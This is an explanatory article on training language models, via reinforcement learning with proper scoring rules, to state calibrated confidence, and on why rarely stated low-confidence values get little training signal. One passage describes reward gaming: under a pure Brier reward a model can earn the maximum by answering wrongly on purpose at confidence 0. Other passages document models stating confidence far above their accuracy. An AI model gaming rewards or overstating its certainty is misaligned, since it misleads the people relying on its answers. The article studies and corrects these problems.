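# Exploration failure when reinforcement learning trains language models to state their confidence

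## Stated confidence, calibration and reinforcement learning

When a language model answers a question, it can also write a number for how likely its answer is to be correct. This number is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. Language models mostly state high numbers, even when their answers are wrong. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. But training can reinforce only the numbers the model actually writes. A model that hardly ever states low confidence is hardly ever rewarded for stating it when it is warranted, so the model can keep stating high confidence. This is a failure of exploration, the term researchers use for trying different actions.

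In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) prompted models to state their confidence as a number from 0 (certain the answer is wrong) to 10 (certain it is right). For example, a model asked which river runs through Turin might answer "the Po" with a confidence of 8.

The Po does run through Turin, but that settles very little about the 8. An answer, once given, is simply right or wrong. Its objective probability of being correct is therefore 1 or 0, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out, and any number in between reflects the limited information or computation behind the estimate. So the 8 can be right only as one of many. If the model states 8 on a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the same illustration and the formal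 condition behind it. Writing c for the stated confidence divided by ten, a model has perfect calibration when

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

No finite set of answers can establish that condition exactly, so researchers estimate how far a model departs from it. For example, suppose a model gives ten answers and six are correct. It states a confidence of 9 on five answers, four of which are correct, and 7 on the other five, two of which are correct.

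To compute expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width. The ECE is the average gap between the share of correct answers and the mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. For example, if a model states a confidence of 9 out of 10 for half its answers and 7 for the rest, and its accuracy is 0.8 and 0.4 respectively, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20.

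The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The four correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81. The two correct answers at 0.7 contribute 0.09 each and the three wrong ones 0.49 each. The total is 2.50, so the Brier score for the ten answers is 0.25. Lower is better for both measures.

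Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well stated confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of correct answers above each possible confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The area equals the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and the lower confidence in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

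If the model instead states 6 every time, its confidence matches its accuracy of 0.6, so the ECE is exactly zero. The Brier score also improves slightly. But every correct answer now ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, warn that a constant equal to average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust. A better fix keeps the original two groups and changes their stated confidence to 8 and 4.

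| Stated confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 on five, 7 on five | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 6 on all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 8 on five, 4 on five | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

In real data too, a method can do well on one of these properties and poorly on the other. Damani and colleagues compared several ways of getting a confidence out of a trained model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. A linear classifier reading the model's internal activations had an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55. The average probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer had a worse ECE, 0.36, but a better AUROC, 0.72. Both figures are therefore needed to compare the methods.

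### Rewards that make honesty pay

ECE describes a whole collection of answers, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score for each response. A scoring rule supplies one: it takes the stated confidence and the correctness of the answer and returns a number. The choice of rule matters more than one might expect. Consider the obvious candidate, which pays c for a correct answer and 1 − c for a wrong one. If the true probability of being correct is p, the expected payment is

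pc + (1 − p)(1 − c) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)c.

This is a straight line in c. When p is above one half, the line slopes upward, so the best policy is to state complete certainty. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right does best by stating 10, so the rule trains overconfidence even though it looks reasonable.

A proper scoring rule avoids this. Its expected value is highest when the stated probability equals the true one, and it is strictly proper if no other stated probability gives an equally high expected value. Most of the literature uses one of two such rules. Both appear here as rewards, so higher is better, but Damani and colleagues write them as losses, with the opposite sign.

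The logarithmic rule gives a reward of log c for a correct answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is p log c + (1 − p) log(1 − c). Its derivative with respect to c is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which equals zero only when p(1 − c) = c(1 − p), or c = p. The second derivative, −p/c² − (1 − p)/(1 − c)², is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, so the expected reward is highest at c = p.

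The Brier rule pays −(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. Multiplying out the expected value gives

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on what the model states. The first is zero at c = p and negative elsewhere, which completes the proof. Misstating confidence therefore lowers the expected reward by exactly (c − p)². A model that states 9 when its chance of being correct is 0.4 loses 0.25 per answer on average.

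Under the logarithmic rule, with natural logarithms, the same misstatement lowers the reward by about 0.75, and this reduction grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1. A wrong answer stated with complete certainty gets a reward of minus infinity, so implementations keep stated confidence slightly above 0 and slightly below 1. The lowest possible Brier reward is −1.

A model that states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 usually cannot give its exact probability, but this does little harm. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that, under mild conditions, the best available report is one of the two allowed values on either side of the true probability. For the Brier rule it is the closer one, because the extra expected penalty depends only on the distance between the report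 and the true probability.

A model rewarded only by the Brier score can collect the best possible reward every time by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding one point for a correct answer, so that the total reward is z − (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states its true probability p of being correct then expects a reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. They also prove that no fixed bonus achieves this for the logarithmic rule, because its penalties have no limit. Under that rule with a one-point bonus, an honest attempt with less than about a 65 percent chance of success earns less on average than a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0. Bani-Harouni and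 colleagues use the logarithmic rule but avoid the problem by fixing the answer first and training only the confidence.

In confidence-aware reinforcement learning, the reward depends on both the correctness of the answer and the confidence the model states with it. The training target is sound in theory, but the question of how a model reaches it remains.

### How the model learns from its own responses

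Suppose that a model, having written its answer, picks one of eleven confidence values, each with some probability. A training step begins by sampling a response, called a rollout: some reasoning, an answer and a confidence. A checker marks the answer and the scoring rule returns the reward. The training program then subtracts a baseline, roughly the reward the model would have expected on that question, and the remainder is the rollout's advantage. The update, averaged over many rollouts, follows

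(gradient of the log-probability of the response) × (advantage).

A model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it acts. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) explains that a policy gradient update raises the probability of choices with above-average reward and lowers that of choices with below-average reward. Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the model's current policy. The model is never shown a correct confidence, so it can learn to state one only by producing it and being rewarded for it.

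Most work on stated confidence uses one of two versions of this procedure. The older, proximal policy optimization or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Its baseline is the prediction of a second network, the value model, which learns alongside the first. PPO also takes several updates from each batch of rollouts, to save on sampling. After the first update, though, the rollouts come from a slightly outdated model, so the objective multiplies each advantage A by a probability ratio ρ: the probability of the choice under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Large changes in ρ proved destructive, and PPO therefore clips the ratio. With the common clipping constant of 0.2, the quantity to maximize is

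min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of it. For a choice with a positive advantage, the incentive to raise its probability ends at a ratio of 1.2; for one with a negative advantage, the incentive to lower it ends at 0.8. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds a useful caution: clipping limits the incentive and puts no hard bound on the ratio itself. The effect on rare choices is easy to work out. If a model states 4 on one percent of occasions and the 4 turns out well, the incentive from that batch runs out at 1.2 percent. A value it already states on 90 percent of occasions never meets the upper limit, because 1.2 times 90 percent is more than certainty.

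Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the value model but keeps the clipped ratio. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, sampling 64 responses to each question and using their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with others to the same prompt.

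GRPO's division by the standard deviation can harm the calibration of stated probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec built a tiny model that picks one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for yes-or-no questions in twenty categories, each with its own true rate of "yes". They used the logarithmic scoring rule as the reward. PPO reduced the ECE to 0.005. GRPO finished at 0.239 and pushed its predictions to 0.01 when the true rate was below one half and to 0.99 when it was above. GRPO without the division reached 0.002. Clipping made almost no difference, even with a constant as small as 0.001. They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to predict the results of gene-perturbation experiments, and GRPO gave an ECE of 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

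This happens because rewards in a group spread out by different amounts depending on the outcome. Once predictions gather above one half, rewards spread more when the outcome is "no", so dividing by the spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for being right. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the distorted target in *AlphaBet*, a study of models that forecast news events. In large groups, training behaves as if each outcome's true probability were divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome, and the results rescaled to sum to one. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.7 and rewards spread twice as much under "no", the model drifts towards 0.82. Subtracting the group average, by contrast, does not change the expected direction of the update.

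Both analyses assume that every rollout in a group is scored against the same outcome, as when all of them forecast one event. When each rollout gives its own answer, and some are right and others wrong, the formula does not directly apply. Damani and colleagues removed the division anyway.

### A correct optimum and a reachable one

Even without that distortion, a model trained with a strictly proper reward and an unbiased update can still fail. Suppose its answers to a certain kind of question are right 40 percent of the time, and it states 9 for 90 percent of them, 7 for 9 percent and 4 for the remaining 1 percent, regardless of which answers are right. Under the Brier rule, the expected rewards are −0.49 for a 9, −0.33 for a 7 and −0.24 for a 4. The honest number, 4, has the highest expected reward, as the proof guarantees.

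But the model almost always states 9, so its average reward is about −0.47. Against that baseline, stating 9 has an expected advantage of only −0.02. Stating 4 has a large advantage, +0.23, but occurs only once in a hundred rollouts. The chance that no response states 4 is 92 percent in a group of eight and still 72 percent in a group of 32. In 43 percent of groups of eight, every response states 9, so the group provides no comparison between confidence values.

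A single 4 can also score below the group average by chance. Suppose six of eight answers are right, one of the correct answers states 4, and the other seven answers state 9. The 4 earns −0.36 against a group average of −0.25, so the update makes the calibrated value even rarer. This noise averages out over enough samples, but a value that appears once in a hundred rollouts accumulates them slowly, and the expected update for each value shrinks along with the probability of stating it.

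Propriety is a property of the reward that determines which confidence value would score best if training compared them all. Which values training does compare depends on the starting confidence distribution, meaning how often the model states each value before reinforcement learning begins. Schulman and colleagues allowed for an optional bonus for keeping choices varied, so the general concern about too little exploration is an old one.

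Wang and colleagues recorded what looks like this failure in a full-sized run. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on the combined reward of correctness and Brier score. The ECE fell, but the AUROC did not rise, and the model tried few different confidence values on each question throughout the run. One run of this kind cannot prove that narrow sampling caused the stall, but the toy set shows how ECE can fall without AUROC rising. A model can move the few confidence values it usually states towards its average accuracy, which removes much of its calibration error, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

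## Why language models state high confidence before calibration training

The toy model above stated a confidence of 9 for 90 percent of its answers. Several research groups have measured real models and found them nearly as repetitive.

### How often models state each value

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence in each answer as an integer from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects; GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems; and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

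| Model | Most common value | Share of the three most common values | Distinct values | Entropy (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1% of answers) | 85.3% | 21 | 1.42 | 81% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 1.88 | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 1.12 | 79% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 1.71 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 0.95 | 78% |
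| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 1.01 | 68% |

Entropy measures how widely the stated values spread. If a model states value i with probability π_i, the entropy in bits is −Σ π_i log₂ π_i. An even spread over all 101 values would give 6.66 bits. The six models' entropies were between 0.95 and 1.88 bits, about the same as choosing evenly among two to four values.

The confidence scores clustered at the top of the scale were too high for the models' accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79 percent of the answers to which it gave a confidence of 100, and GPT-5.2 was right on 85 percent of those to which it gave 95.

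In this experiment each model produced its most probable response, so the counts show how stated confidence varies between questions. Reinforcement learning depends on how often an improbable confidence value appears among random responses to the same question. Wang and colleagues came closer to those conditions by drawing ten responses to each question in a set of mathematics problems from three off-the-shelf reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of its responses. Stated confidence was concentrated at high values for both right and wrong answers.

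Some small models hardly vary their confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers seven models with three to nine billion parameters, which were asked for a percentage with a minimal prompt. Six of the seven stated 95 percent or more on over 87 percent of the trials that produced a readable number. Two never stated low confidence across more than 500 trials. Offering ten confidence categories instead did not help, and it disrupted the models' performance on the questions. The study classes this as a failure of validity rather than calibration, because a nearly constant output does not measure anything.

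Models also state high confidence on questions they mostly get wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. The models were right 16 to 29 percent of the time, and their average stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. On four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Models also state high confidence on tasks without a single right answer. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models graded how difficult texts were to read and rated their own confidence from 1 to 9. They rarely gave a confidence rating below 7, even on Greek textbooks, whose difficulty they judged poorly.

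Each of these distributions depends on the prompt as well as the model. When Karmakar and Chatterjee used one wording of the task, Mistral-7B almost never stated a readable confidence on three of their five benchmarks, and the count excludes responses without one. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss, and asked the same 250 trivia questions in each role. Calibration varied drastically between roles.

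### Imitation of human text

Language models learn by predicting the next word in human writing, so the confidence figures they give most often may be the ones people write most often. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a 2024 suggestion by Xiong and colleagues that models imitate the way people express uncertainty. One way to test this is to count how often people write each figure.

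Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted the percentages in part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and found spikes at 50, 95 and 100. Frequency alone doesn't explain why models often state 95 and 100, because it would also favour 50, and no model in the table above states 50 most often. Many of these percentages also don't express confidence in an answer. Zhou and coauthors suggest that some come from phrases like "100% organic" and "95% confidence interval".

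Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, compared the confidences stated by GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B with the percentages in a set of reading-comprehension exercises, in Wikipedia text and in Reddit conversations. None of the three sources matched the models. For example, the models most often stated 95, which was infrequent in the exercises. Obadinma and Zhu then counted only Reddit phrases of the form "X% sure" or "X% confident", and found a distribution that leaned towards high values and resembled the models' own. They concluded that models probably copy conversational exaggeration. This is the best direct evidence for imitation, though it rests on the shapes of histograms and on one small corpus.

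On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, people express less certainty when they answer questions than when they ask them. Zhou and coauthors found "I'm sure" and "It must be" 104 times per million words in answers and 280 times in questions, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions. Even "100%" often expressed doubt. Of 100 sampled uses, 44 came with a negation, as in "not always 100% reliable", and only 3 expressed complete certainty. A model that imitated the people who answer questions would therefore hedge more than the people who ask them.

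Models may imitate some other kind of text. Ulmer and colleagues ranked words like "probably" and "certainly" by how often they occur in several bodies of text and by how often commercial models used them. The correlations between the rankings were moderate for words (0.33 to 0.53, where 1 would mean identical rankings) and weaker for numerical confidence values (0.06 to 0.47). Developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models had learned from these texts.

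Changing the scale gives a cleaner test of whether models choose confidence numbers out of verbal habit. If a model converted an internal estimate to the scale in the prompt, then raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, with 60 now meaning no confidence, should make its numbers spread out over the new range. When Dai and Wang made this change, the models' numbers stayed clustered near the top of the scale. With unusual ranges such as 0 to 73, the models still preferred round numbers. They seem to prefer particular numbers as words, which imitation would explain, although it explains why the numbers are round better than why they are so high.

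### What pretraining leaves and later training adds

The first stage of training, called pretraining, produces a base model that continues text. Developers then train the base model on examples of instructions with good responses (instruction tuning), and often on human judgements about which of two responses is better (preference training). Finding out which stage produces overconfidence requires comparing base models with their finished versions, and most studies do not make this comparison. Wang and colleagues, for example, use "base models" to mean released checkpoints before any confidence training.

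Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the comparison with six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They presented each of the four options in MMLU questions in turn and measured the model's confidence that the option was correct in three ways. They read the probability of the option's letter, asked whether the option was correct and read the probability of the word "true", and asked for a percentage. They also ran the finished models with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Averaging their results over the six pairs gives the following calibration errors.

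| Average ECE | Base model | Instruction-tuned, no chat template | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Post-training makes calibration worse on every measure, and the chat template makes it slightly worse still. But the base models' stated percentages are already poorly calibrated.

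Five of the six base models had an ECE above 0.25, so at least some of their error came from confidence that was too high. ECE includes errors in both directions, but confidence that is too low can contribute at most 0.25 here. Exactly one option in four is correct, so a model that stated 0 percent every time would have an ECE of 0.25. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.52, so at least 0.27 of its error came from confidence that was too high.

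The base models' average ECE of 0.39 is much closer to the score of a model that picks percentages evenly at random (about 0.31) than to that of a model that always states 95 (0.70). With the chat template, four of the six finished models scored between 0.65 and 0.71, about the same as always stating 95. The most natural reading is that pretraining leaves a model with percentages that carry little information, and that later training pushes them to the top of the scale. A histogram of the base models' percentages would test this better than ECE can.

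These figures don't show how much of the high stated confidence comes from instruction tuning and how much from preference training, because the finished models had been through both. The evidence on instruction tuning alone is thin. Ulmer and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples from each of four instruction-tuning datasets and counted words that strengthen a claim, such as "certainly", and words that weaken it, such as "might". Strengthening words outnumbered weakening ones in three of the four datasets. But in most of the datasets, the majority of the words they counted were neutral or ambiguous, so the imbalance is mild.

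Preference training can raise stated confidence through the reward model, a network that predicts which responses people will prefer. Developers usually train this network first, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. According to a summary by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward models often give higher scores to responses with high stated confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. If a reward model scores the same answer higher with "confidence 95" than with "confidence 60", reinforcement learning makes 95 more likely on every kind of question, for right and wrong answers alike. Unlike a proper scoring rule, such a reward depends on the stated confidence but not on whether the answer is correct.

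Reward models show a slightly different bias when confidence is expressed in words. According to Ulmer and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that reward models scored plain statements above statements with strengthening words, and gave negative scores to statements with weakening words. These reward models therefore penalized doubt without favouring emphasis, but the practical effect on a model's prose is much the same because a plain statement already sounds certain. A model that states its confidence as a number has no equivalent neutral option.

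One older result is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that preference training ruins stated confidence. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models with preference training stated confidence that was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. The newer models in the table show the reverse, with an average error of 0.61 for stated percentages against 0.22 for the probability of the answer's letter. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, including those the model would never have chosen. But Karmakar and Chatterjee asked only about the models' own answers and still found, on MMLU-Pro, that stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above the probability of the answer.

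### Confidence in a model's own answers

In ordinary use, a model rates an answer it has just written. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this affects its stated confidence by placing the same answer in either the model's own turn or the user's message, then asking the model how confident it was in the answer. Stated percentages were on average 18 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn. When the models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", the difference was 27 points. The effect also appeared with GPT-5.2 (11 points for percentages) and on mathematics problems (10 points).

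Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having produced an answer as evidence for it. Language models also tend to agree with their users, but that tendency would raise confidence in the user's answer, not the model's own. Differences between the answers cannot explain the higher confidence in the model's own answers, because each answer was presented both as the model's and as the user's. The wording of the prompt may have contributed, however, since the prompt for percentages also changed from "your answer" to "the answer".

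This bias explains only part of the overconfidence. The confidences a model gives to the four options of one question should sum to 100 percent. When the options appeared in the model's turn, the average sums ranged from about 198 to 315 percent, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When the options appeared in the user's message, the sums were still 135 to 243 percent. The size of the bias also varies widely between models. In Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages, it was only 1.5 points, yet that model's expected calibration error (ECE) with the chat template was 0.41.

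### Components that write high confidence

Other researchers have looked for where in a model high confidence numbers originate. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Before the model writes a number, these components together produce a score for every possible next token.

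In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two instruction-tuned models with three billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered a factual question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. To measure the pull towards high confidence, the researchers subtracted the models' average score for six numbers between 0 and 30 from their average score for six numbers between 70 and 99. They then replaced each wrong answer with the correct one, kept the rest of the text the same, and recorded how the measure changed.

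The researchers selected cases in which putting in the correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence, and traced which connections between components accounted for the difference. These connections ran mainly through middle and late layers. Cutting the 3,000 most important ones, fewer than 0.6 percent of the total, removed 74 to 79 percent of the bias towards high numbers. At least eight of the ten most important components recurred across different sets of questions, so the model seems to use the same mechanism across subjects.

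Interfering with these components changes stated confidence across all answers, including the correct ones. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Zhao and colleagues replaced the output of the ten components in Llama-3.2-3B with a fixed average, and the ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018. The Brier score after the change was 0.161, close to the 0.16 that a model would score if it were right on 20 percent of questions and stated 20 percent confidence every time. The intervention may therefore have replaced one nearly constant confidence level with a lower one. AUROC would show whether stated confidence had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the evaluation relied on ECE, the Brier score and plots of accuracy against confidence.

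A second study suggests that models express certainty by default. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which, for example, a pencil lies in one of three boxes. The model can be certain where the pencil is if the story rules out two boxes, but should express doubt if it rules out only one. In the uncertain stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14 percent of the time when it could use words like "might", and 27 percent when it could reply "I don't know". When it had to give a score from 1 to 5, it stated 5 in 80 percent of the uncertain stories.

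Mazzaccara and colleagues then decomposed the model's middle layers into features, patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of content. Twenty features controlled expressions of uncertainty. Suppressing them reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99 percent to zero. Suppressing the twenty features most closely linked to certainty had no effect. So the model relied on specific features to express doubt but had no comparable set for certainty.

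Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors when the model expressed uncertainty in words, 30 of 82 when it used "I don't know", and 1 of 241 when it used numerical scores. In those 241 cases, the model gave the score 5 an average probability of 0.95, and strengthening the features hardly changed that probability. This fits the narrow distributions above and means that a model that can write "might" in the right place can still be almost unable to write a low number. The test was small, though. It covered one model with its reasoning mode switched off, and in the numerical version the model gave its score without first writing an answer.

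Neither study explains how the mechanism arose. All three models had already been instruction-tuned, so the same components could come from pretraining, later training or both.

### Correctness information that the stated number leaves out

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to state higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones only to the extent that the model's internal activity distinguishes the two. If the activity did not distinguish them at all, the model's best strategy under a proper scoring rule would be to state its average accuracy every time.

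Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B, an instruction-tuned model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model answered 57 percent correctly but stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7 percent. Its stated confidence predicted correctness barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of its probabilities for the first token it wrote was a much better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.701. Cacioli also trained linear classifiers to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. Their AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.837 depending on the layer and position, and the best one used a middle layer.

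Such a classifier may not show self-knowledge, because it could learn from its training labels which kinds of question are hard without detecting anything the model itself uses. This objection matters less for reinforcement learning, which also learns from correctness labels and can use any pattern in the activations. It does not apply to the entropy result, which involves no training.

The calibration gap between a model's probabilities and its stated confidence exists before instruction tuning. In base models, the probability of the word "true" had an average ECE of 0.10, while the stated percentage had an average of 0.39. For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the two figures were 0.04 and 0.52. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarizes a review by Steyvers and Peters that finds a similar gap across the wider literature.

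Most of this evidence comes from small models, and the stated confidence of larger ones may leave out less information about whether an answer is right. Dai and Wang measured AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88 for stated confidence, even though each model used only a few values. A model that states 95 on most right answers and 90 on most wrong ones ranks them fairly well but is still overconfident on the wrong ones. A good part of calibrating such a model is widening the gap between numbers it already uses in different situations.

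It is less clear why the information does not affect the stated number. Cacioli reports a finding by Miao and Ungar (2026) that models represent the correctness of an answer and the confidence they will state along perpendicular directions in their internal activity. Activity can change along one direction without changing along the other, so a model could represent an answer as doubtful without stating lower confidence.

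In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) followed the same step through training by translating the activations at each layer into the confidence digits the model would write if it stopped there. Before training, both right and wrong answers ended up with mostly high digits. After reinforcement learning with the combined reward of correctness and Brier score, wrong answers moved towards low digits in the late layers, while the model's representations as a whole changed little. They conclude that training sharpened an existing structure. Their results are also consistent with training having built a new connection between existing information and the output, which would be equally encouraging for training.

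Cacioli tested whether fine-tuning could get a model to express this information. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set a target confidence between 5 and 95 percent. The preregistered plan kept only questions on which the model's most frequent answer was correct. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, and after fine-tuning the AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Cacioli then added the excluded questions, with their low targets, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. Shuffling the targets among the questions gave 0.501, so the gain came from the match between confidence and correctness. The successful run was exploratory. It also lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and the model stated almost nothing except 5 and 95. Still, with the same fine-tuning settings, the model learned to separate right answers from wrong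 ones only when the training data contained enough low confidences.

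## How rarely stated values lose their training signal

Cacioli could add low confidences to a fine-tuning dataset by hand. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce them itself, and the training signal for each confidence value depends on how often the model states it. Wang and colleagues treat stating a confidence as a single choice from a fixed list of values, which makes this dependence easy to derive.

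### The push on each value

Suppose a model has written its reasoning and its answer and now picks one of K confidence values. It computes a score for each value, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits η_1, …, η_K into probabilities:

π_i = exp(η_i) / Σ_j exp(η_j).

Let u_i be the expected reward for stating value i, and let J = Σ_j π_j u_j be the model's average reward. Training moves each logit in proportion to the derivative of J with respect to that logit. Raising η_i increases π_i at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers every other π_j at the rate π_i π_j, so

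∂J/∂η_i = π_i(1 − π_i)u_i − Σ_{j≠i} π_i π_j u_j = π_i(u_i − J).

The push on a value is therefore its probability times its expected advantage. A value with a large advantage still gets little push if the model almost never states it. Adding a bonus for correct answers doesn't change the push, because the model has already written its answer when it states its confidence, so the bonus adds the same expected amount to every u_i and to J.

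For example, suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being correct, and the model states 0.9 with probability 0.99 and 0.3 with probability 0.01. The expected Brier rewards are −0.57 for stating 0.9 and −0.21 for stating 0.3. The average reward is −0.5664, so stating 0.3 has an advantage of 0.3564 and a training signal of 0.01 × 0.3564, or about 0.0036. If the model stated the two values equally often, the average reward would be −0.39 and the training signal for 0.3 would be 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, about 25 times as large.

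The weak push also takes a long time to build up. The table assumes that each training step adds exactly the computed push to each logit.

| Starting probability of stating 0.3 | First push toward 0.3 | Steps until the model states 0.3 half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | about 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.0036 | about 150 |
| 0.001 | 0.00036 | about 1,400 |

When the value is ten times rarer, the wait is roughly ten times longer. Raising the probability from 1 percent to 10 percent takes about 130 of the 150 steps in the third row.

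### Two bounds for narrow distributions

Wang and colleagues turn the formula into a bound. The average reward J lies between the best and the worst expected reward, so no value's advantage can exceed the difference between them, Δ, and the push on value i is at most π_i Δ. If the model states one value with probability 1 − q and all the others together with probability q, the pushes on the others add up to at most qΔ. The dominant value's reward has weight 1 − q in the average, so its advantage is also at most qΔ in size, and so is its push. The sizes of all the pushes then add up to at most 2qΔ. In the example, q is 0.01 and Δ is 0.36, so the limit is 0.0072, and the actual total is 0.0071.

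Stating 0.9 costs the model 0.36 per rollout compared with the honest value, yet 0.9 has an advantage of only −0.0036.

Their second result concerns the cost of a narrow distribution. Let p be the true chance of being correct, and let M be the probability that the stated confidence lies within a distance δ of p. The expected Brier loss is then at least

p(1 − p) + δ²(1 − M).

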